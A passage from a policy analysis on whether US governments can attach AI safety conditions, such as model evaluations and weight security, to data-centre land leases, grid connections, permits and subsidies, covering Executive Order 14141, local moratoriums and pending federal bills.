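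Federal land may become more valuable to labs as local opposition grows, because public infrastructure there is generally exempt from local zoning. *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the Constitution's Property Clause lets Congress set strict terms for using the land, such as monthly reports and compliance with state and local permits. These terms are proposals, not a description of existing leases. A lease can also bind a lab directly if the leasing agency requires every tenant to sign its conditions.

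### Why a utility can't easily refuse a lab

A regulated utility has a local monopoly and in return must serve the customers in its area. Jermyn and Zimmerman (2025), lawyers at the Environmental Defense Fund, trace this duty to common law and state statutes. The duty has limits, but it generally requires a utility to connect new customers and keep serving them adequately. Energy Central's *Is “obligation to serve” an obstacle to fair electric markets?* quotes a Michigan commission employee who wrote in 2008 that a utility can't serve only the customers it finds convenient or profitable.

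Utilities also may not unduly discriminate, so they need a reason connected with the service to treat customers differently. Large-load tariffs meet this standard because a very large customer needs more equipment and causes a larger loss if it leaves.

Suppose two companies with equally good credit each want 500 MW at neighbouring sites, one to stream films and the other to train frontier models. If they use power in the same way, they need the same equipment and put the same strain on the grid. The utility would find it hard to justify refusing only the AI company, however dangerous its models might be.

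A commission that ordered the refusal would probably face a court challenge. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether FERC's predecessor could ban racial discrimination in hiring by the companies it regulated. The Court held that the regulator could consider discrimination only where it affected the regulator's own work, for example by adding improper costs to electricity rates. It reasoned that the duty to protect the "public interest" wasn't a general licence to promote public welfare. The ruling doesn't bind state courts interpreting state laws, but a lab could make the same argument to them.

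Commissions have a stronger case for examining a lab's safety plans where those plans affect the grid. A commission could reasonably ask how quickly a campus's power demand would fall if the lab had to stop a model in an emergency, because suddenly losing a gigawatt of demand can disturb the whole network.

Some states are loosening utilities' duty to serve. Under Utah's Senate Bill 132, the local utility has 90 days to decide whether it can serve a customer of 100 MW or more without significant investment, Latitude Media reports. If it can't, the customer may find its own supply, on or off the grid. This makes it easier for the utility to refuse a customer, but refusing gives it less leverage because the customer can get power elsewhere.

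### What an off-grid plant changes

A site with its own power plant and no grid connection needs neither a tariff nor a grid study. The state utility commission may still have some control if the developer sells power to a tenant, because state law may then treat the developer as a utility. A developer has asked Mississippi's commission to rule that such sales don't make it a utility, according to Development Docket (2026). If the commission agrees, a developer could sell power to a lab with no review of its rates or plans. A Colorado bill would also put companies that supply off-grid power to data centres outside the commission's control, according to testimony published by the Colorado General Assembly (2026).

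A data centre that generates its own power still needs land, water and usually a gas pipeline, and its power plant needs an air permit. Air regulators can delay a project for months, but they assess the plant's emissions and not the AI models. They have leverage only if they enforce their rules, and in Southaven SpaceXAI ran its first turbines without a permit.

A government that wants to pause every large data centre therefore has to withhold environmental permits as well as grid connections. According to Linklaters, New York's July 2026 order pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for new data centres that could use 50 MW or more. Texas paused both permits and grid connections. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reports that the state's environmental regulator began approving permits again in November, after Abbott had lost his bid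 for re-election. The grid audit was due to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

### What communities have stopped

Local governments in the US adopted more than 300 bans or moratoriums on data centres between 2023 and June 2026, most of them in 2026 (Chang, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, 2026). New York's is the first to cover a whole state. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but the governor vetoed it. Hill County, outside Dallas, approved a one-year pause in May after several developers approached it within weeks (Insurance Journal, *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke*, 2026).

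On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 local data-centre measures, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that citizens started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters sided against data centres.

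Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright and four that banned those using more than 25 MW, a fortieth of what a one-gigawatt campus uses. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the votes in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Applied Digital was already building a large campus there, so some voters may have had a stake in it.

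These votes and moratoriums have slowed construction less than one might expect from their number. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found that, of about 21 GW planned in areas with moratoriums, only three projects totalling 2.3 GW were likely to be late (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). Most moratoriums didn't cover the site, didn't affect a permit the project still needed, or would end too soon to delay it. The count predates the November votes and leaves out the Texas permit pause. It also can't include projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

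Opposition to a specific project can do more. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) says that Indiana communities had stopped at least 13 data centres by December 2025. In Tucson, Arizona, Amazon withdrew as the tenant of a project after residents objected to the water it would use for cooling, according to Caltech. The city council also rejected the project and adopted rules for large water users, but the developer carried on.

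### What opponents asked for

Few of these campaigns were about AI safety. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear plant. When Gallup asked opponents why, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. Others mentioned pollution, local quality of life, or costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), which surveyed more than 3,200 adults, found that opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

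The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres had risen by 12 points since March 2026, while views on AI regulation had hardly changed. Some objections to data centres concern the AI industry more broadly. In a survey of 6,872 voters reported by Fortune (2026), 67% cited rising energy bills, and 59% objected that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations.

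The best-known exception is a federal bill for a moratorium on AI data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presents the bill as a way to protect humanity. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* casts doubt on whether local opponents and AI safety advocates will stay allied, because people who stop a data centre near their homes may lose interest in the wider question.

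A company can also satisfy local demands without changing its models. The median opponent or undecided person in the Virginia survey would support a local data centre in return for a one-time tax rebate of $10,000, although 22% wanted more than $1 million. The researchers calculate that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which is less than a gigawatt site loses when its chips sit idle for two weeks. A county that accepted such a deal would have used up its leverage without gaining anything on safety.

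### Before and after construction

A public body has the most legal power before construction, when it can still refuse the project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that governments increasingly adopt restrictions before a developer has proposed anything. Once officials issue permits, they can usually enforce only the permits' conditions. The pauses in New York and Texas did not affect existing data centres.

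The company's own position weakens over the same period. At first it can take its project elsewhere, but a finished building can't move, and its owner loses money every month it stands idle. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain. A government can take advantage of this only if it has kept a legal way to halt operations at the site. For example, a federal agency's lease could let it suspend operations if a lab skipped its safety tests, but the agency would have to include that term before construction began.

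A threat to shut down a data centre can be hard to carry out once the government depends on it. Jeremy Fisher of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, says two data centres planned in We Energies' territory would use as much power as all the utility's residential customers (St. John, *How states are trying to keep AI data centers off your power*). If regulators shut one down, they might have to find someone else to pay for its power plants. The federal government's support for xAI in the Southaven lawsuit is a national example.

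A local government's dependence on data centre taxes seems to protect existing sites more than new ones. Loudoun County, Virginia, relies heavily on these taxes, yet its board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline shown alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. The county keeps the revenue from the data centres it already has.

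### Would the computing move abroad?

Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that a moratorium would move data centres to places with weaker rules. When Singapore paused new ones from 2019 to 2022, Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The Gulf states also want to attract AI companies. A country that drives data centres away loses the investment and its leverage over the companies that run them.

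Singapore's neighbours were close substitutes for it, but a frontier lab leaving the United States would have fewer good options. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a lab could open a site in the United Arab Emirates about as quickly as in the United States, though with the risk of an Iranian attack, and that a site in Germany would take much longer. A lab would also need American permission to send advanced chips to many countries. Purser acknowledges that the United States has significant leverage over the supply of those chips, though she expects that leverage to erode.

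Projects can move fairly easily between American towns and states. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund told Inside Climate News that separate municipal rules could shift development from one place to another, and she wants statewide standards. Even a statewide rule may have little effect in a small market. The New York–New Jersey area had 657 MW of data centres in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia.

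The relocation argument is therefore strong against a local ban or any condition that costs more than moving, but much weaker against a cheap nationwide requirement such as outside testing.

### Should energy regulators judge AI?

Utility commissions employ engineers, accountants and lawyers who know about power. Few of them could judge whether a lab had tested a model properly, and they already work full time protecting ratepayers. Commissions in different states might also reach different conclusions.

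A commission or county could leave judging the models to a body with the right expertise and require its certificate, just as a building permit may depend on an environmental agency's approval. But lawmakers would first have to create the certificate and give the commission authority to demand it. Purser argues that Congress should regulate the technology directly, for example by giving a federal institute the power to require evaluations of frontier models.

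Direct regulation has the advantage of applying to a lab wherever it rents its chips. Infrastructure permits could still help enforce it, because a lab can't hide a gigawatt campus or quickly replace one. But it would be hard to penalise one company this way without disrupting others that share its site. If a regulator cut the power to Colossus 2 because Anthropic had broken a rule, it would also stop SpaceXAI's and Cursor's work there.

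## Attempts to attach safety conditions to infrastructure

The clearest attempt to make AI safety a condition of infrastructure lasted just over six months. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered developers federal land for frontier AI data centres and listed the conditions they would have to meet. President Trump revoked it on 23 July, before the Energy Department had invited bids for any site.

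### What Executive Order 14141 asked for

The order directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each, choose developers by the end of June 2025, and aim to have the data centres at full capacity by the end of 2027. Its text in the Federal Register lists the terms the departments were to put in the leases.

Leaseholders would have had to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards for buildings, chips and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied the risks of advanced models, was to help choose the standards.

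A company that owned or operated a frontier data centre on federal land would also have signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute, agreeing to cooperate on research and evaluations. The memorandum was to cover models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so it would have included a model trained on private land in Texas and then run on a federal site. But the order set no standard that a model had to meet, gave the institute no power to delay a release, and did not require labs to report safety incidents.

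The rules on cost were stricter. Developers had to pay for environmental reviews, new transmission lines, the eventual removal of the data centre and market rent for the land. They also had to obtain enough new clean power by the time the data centre was running, and match it to the site's use hour by hour. The later Ratepayer Protection Pledge has no such deadline.

### Whom the duties bound

These duties applied to private companies that signed a contract with one of the two departments. The order let one company own a site and another operate it, and didn't clearly cover a lab that only rented computing power there.

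If the Abilene campus had been on federal land, its landlords and Oracle would probably have had to sign the memorandum, but OpenAI might not have had to. Oracle can't let the government test OpenAI's models unless its contract with OpenAI allows it, so the testing duty would have bound OpenAI only if Oracle had written it into that contract. The security standards, however, applied to model weights at the site regardless of who owned them.

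Enforcement depended mostly on the leases. The government could have treated a refusal to sign the memorandum as a breach of the lease, but would have struggled to penalise a company that signed and then cooperated half-heartedly. Only the safeguards for computing hardware were to have their own penalties, under regulations due within a year.

The departments could also leave out terms that they thought conflicted with national security or the public interest. Outsiders couldn't have made them include those terms, because the order created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

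### How the order ended

The timetable had slipped well before the revocation. The order called for the departments to invite bids by 31 March 2025. In April the Department of Energy instead asked for information about 16 possible sites and said this wasn't a solicitation. On 24 July, the day after the revocation, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) still described the solicitations as "forthcoming". The department therefore had no leaseholders for the conditions to apply to.

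The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the old order's terms on diversity and clean energy, which it called "DEI and climate requirements". Trump's new order dropped the safety terms as well. Combining safety with more divisive policies probably made the safety terms easier to lose, although Trump could have kept them.

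A data centre can qualify for federal support under the new order if it costs more than $500 million, adds more than 100 MW of demand or matters to national security, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Officials can also designate other projects. The size thresholds don't depend on how a lab tests or protects its models.

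If the departments had signed leases before July, the safety conditions might have remained in force after the order ended, because a contract binds the government too. But the government and a leaseholder can agree to change a lease, and few companies would refuse an offer to drop their obligations. Safety terms in a lease would therefore survive a change of government only if the new government wanted to keep them.

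### What federal leases have asked for since

In September and October 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for the four sites it had chosen, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The department's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets out the terms for about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The table compares these terms with those of the revoked order.

| | Executive Order 14141 | Oak Ridge request |
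|---|---|---|
| Security | Standards chosen by the government, covering model weights | A plan proposed by the applicant and refined with the department |
| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Not among the lease requirements |
| Foreign involvement | Companies report investors, and agencies can exclude them | Majority American ownership, with continuing reviews |
| Power | New clean supply, matched hour by hour | New supply of any kind, which may open after the data centre |
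| Cost of grid connection | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Enforcement | Lease terms, plus penalties for breaking hardware rules | Department can end the lease |

Security conditions have survived better than evaluation conditions. An applicant at Oak Ridge must plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, and the department will review security throughout the lease. It can end the lease if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce enough, or because of foreign influence. Leaseholders must report relevant changes in ownership within 15 business days.

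However, a good security plan does little to help an applicant win. The department gives most weight to what the government would receive for the land and to the applicant's finances. The security plan is one of 17 parts of the project plan, which is among the least important factors. The department also intends to base security requirements on existing standards and the needs of each site, so they might not include strong protection for model weights.

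A leaseholder at Oak Ridge can't sublet without the Department of Energy's written approval, which the department may withhold "for any justifiable reason". This is an ordinary property term, but the department could use it to make a lab accept safety evaluations before moving in, even if the leaseholder is a data-centre developer with no models of its own. A lab could still argue that it was buying a computing service, not subletting land, so a lease would need to require approval for both.

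The question of attaching safety conditions to infrastructure may soon become practical. In July, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (NNSA, 2026). The planned 1 GW data centre would have about 2 GW of on-site generation, at first from gas and later from nuclear power. The announcement mentions safety and security evaluations but not testing of AI models, so the evaluations probably concern the site.

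Nine days later, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) reported on a project at a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah. At the cost per gigawatt assumed earlier, $100 billion would pay for about 2.6 GW of data centres, more than twice the size of Colossus 2. The Department of Energy expects the partnership to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

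### Special compute zones

After Biden's order, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed a bolder version of the same exchange in the last part of its series *Compute in America*. It called for "Special Compute Zones", each with room for a cluster of at least 5 GW, about four times the size of Colossus 2. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants, and in return labs and computing companies would commit to protecting their models from foreign governments.

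The argument is that competition leads each lab to spend too little on security, even though the whole country suffers if an adversary steals a powerful model. A lab that defends itself against the best state-backed hackers has to spend money and may have to slow down, so it falls behind if its rivals don't do the same. Faster access to power could change this, because a lab that accepted the security requirements would gain time instead of losing it.

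IFP thought Biden's order had the right premise but three faults. The order had no adequate plan for speeding up permits or dealing with shortages of equipment such as gas turbines. It allowed only clean power, although gas plants were quicker to build. Its security requirements were too weak to stop determined foreign governments.

If a zone let a 5 GW site open a year sooner, the time saved would be worth about $27 billion on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures, which could pay for a lot of security. But a lab will accept the security requirements only if it can't get power as quickly without them. Since IFP made its proposal, the federal government has offered large data centres faster reviews and financial support without generally requiring this level of security, and many developers have turned to private gas plants. To give labs a reason to accept the requirements, the government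 would have to offer something extra or make its existing help conditional on them.

The zones would also solve only part of the safety problem, because protecting weights stops other people from stealing a dangerous model but doesn't stop its developer from releasing it too early.

### AI Now's conditions on public money

The AI Now Institute wants to end federal subsidies for data centres and attach strict conditions to any that remain. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* would apply these conditions to grants, loans, tax breaks and other existing support. Companies would have to pay the full cost of the power plants and transmission they need, use local renewable power at all hours, and give up state and local tax breaks. Other conditions cover wages, share buybacks and executives' pay.

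The enforcement proposals are more useful for AI safety than the conditions themselves, which don't mention model evaluations, AI incidents or the security of weights. A company that broke the terms would automatically repay money in proportion to the breach. Inspectors would rely on evidence such as audited utility bills rather than the company's word. Repeat offenders would lose their support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more. Companies would also have to disclose who owned, financed and used each data centre, so a regulator could see which lab was behind a project.

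The institute cites the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, as both a warning and a model. Many of the law's conditions weren't legally binding, and officials dropped them when implementing it. But one provision restricts joint research and licensing with certain foreign companies, and the government can recover up to the full subsidy from a company that breaks it. A similar clause could require a lab to repay public money if it stopped cooperating with safety tests.

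On federal land, the AI Now Institute would go further and allow only publicly owned data centres that serve public research. A commercial lab couldn't build there, so this would be an alternative to the exchange IFP wants.

For labs, the burden of even the milder conditions could outweigh the benefit of federal support. Requiring renewable power at every hour could delay a site by months, and a well-funded lab would rather give up a subsidy than wait. The institute might welcome that, because it opposes subsidising the industry, but the government would then have no agreement through which to require safety tests.

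### States, towns and other countries

No known state, local or foreign programme from 2025 or 2026 makes power, land or tax relief depend on evaluating models or reporting AI incidents. The Irish, British and US state programmes described earlier instead set conditions on power supply, location, investment or jobs.

The nearest parallel is a federal export rule of January 2025. According to IFP, it limited how many advanced chips many foreign data centres could receive and set strict requirements for those that wanted them. In May the Trump administration announced it would withdraw the rule. Conditions are easier to attach to chips than to electricity, because few companies make chips and a data centre can't make its own.

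### Rules aimed at labs directly

Direct rules apply to a lab because it develops a model. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. A lab can't avoid these duties by moving a data centre to Nevada.

A federal executive order of June 2026 bars the licensing of AI models. The ban itself places no requirements on labs, so it contains nothing they could agree to in exchange for land or power. Congress could still create a licence by law.

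In September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire their auditors before they know the standards.

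Infrastructure doesn't appear to have been part of that bargain. Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business had already signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, so the White House has promises from them about both power and safety. But it hasn't linked the two, so a company that misses the auditor deadline doesn't lose a federal lease or a place in the queue for power.

Congress has three stronger proposals before it, none of which is law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

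- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models' unintended actions harmed other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

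None of the three seems to offer labs land, power or faster permits in return. They would impose duties by law, so they don't depend on a lab wanting something from the government.

### Leases compared with laws

| | Conditions in a federal lease | Direct federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Labs covered | Those using federal sites, if the terms bind tenants | All that meet the law's definition |
| New law needed | No, if existing leasing powers allow the terms | Yes |
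| Power to block a model | None under Executive Order 14141 | Yes, under all three bills |
| How a lab can avoid it | Use private land | Stay outside the law's definition or jurisdiction |
| How a later government can end it | Stop offering the terms or agree to change them | Persuade Congress to repeal it, or enforce it weakly |

The main advantage of attaching safety conditions to infrastructure is that the executive branch can start without waiting for Congress. Biden's order relied on federal departments' existing powers to lease land. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

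Large sites are also hard to hide, whereas a lab can keep a new model secret for months. Labs should accept cheap conditions if doing so saves time, since opening a gigawatt site a week sooner is worth about $100 million.

So far, though, federal land hasn't been a quick option. NNSA took nearly ten months from inviting proposals at Savannah River to choosing a company to negotiate with. Sites with their own power plants have opened in 13 months on average. A lab that could build that fast on private land would have little reason to accept extra conditions on federal land.

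The largest labs have built data centres on private land, including Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene, so Biden's order wouldn't have applied to those sites. A lab could also use a federal site for routine work and keep its most dangerous models elsewhere. The conditions would then apply mainly to companies that needed the government's help, which aren't necessarily the ones with the riskiest models.

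A more basic objection is that giving labs power sooner in exchange for safety measures makes the problem worse if the main danger is that they are developing AI faster than anyone can make it safe. The trade is easier to defend for security measures than for evaluations that can't stop a release. Security measures make a lab that would have built the site anyway harder to steal from, but with such evaluations the lab gets its computing sooner whatever the tests find.

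Leases are also a practical way to set security requirements, because guards, locks and network controls belong to a particular building and its landlord can inspect them. A law that applies to the developer is a better way to control model releases, because a release affects people everywhere and the lab can carry it out from any data centre it rents.

The Energy Department could still require any lab using its Savannah River site to let government evaluators test the models it runs. The department had not signed a lease there when it announced the negotiations with Amentum.
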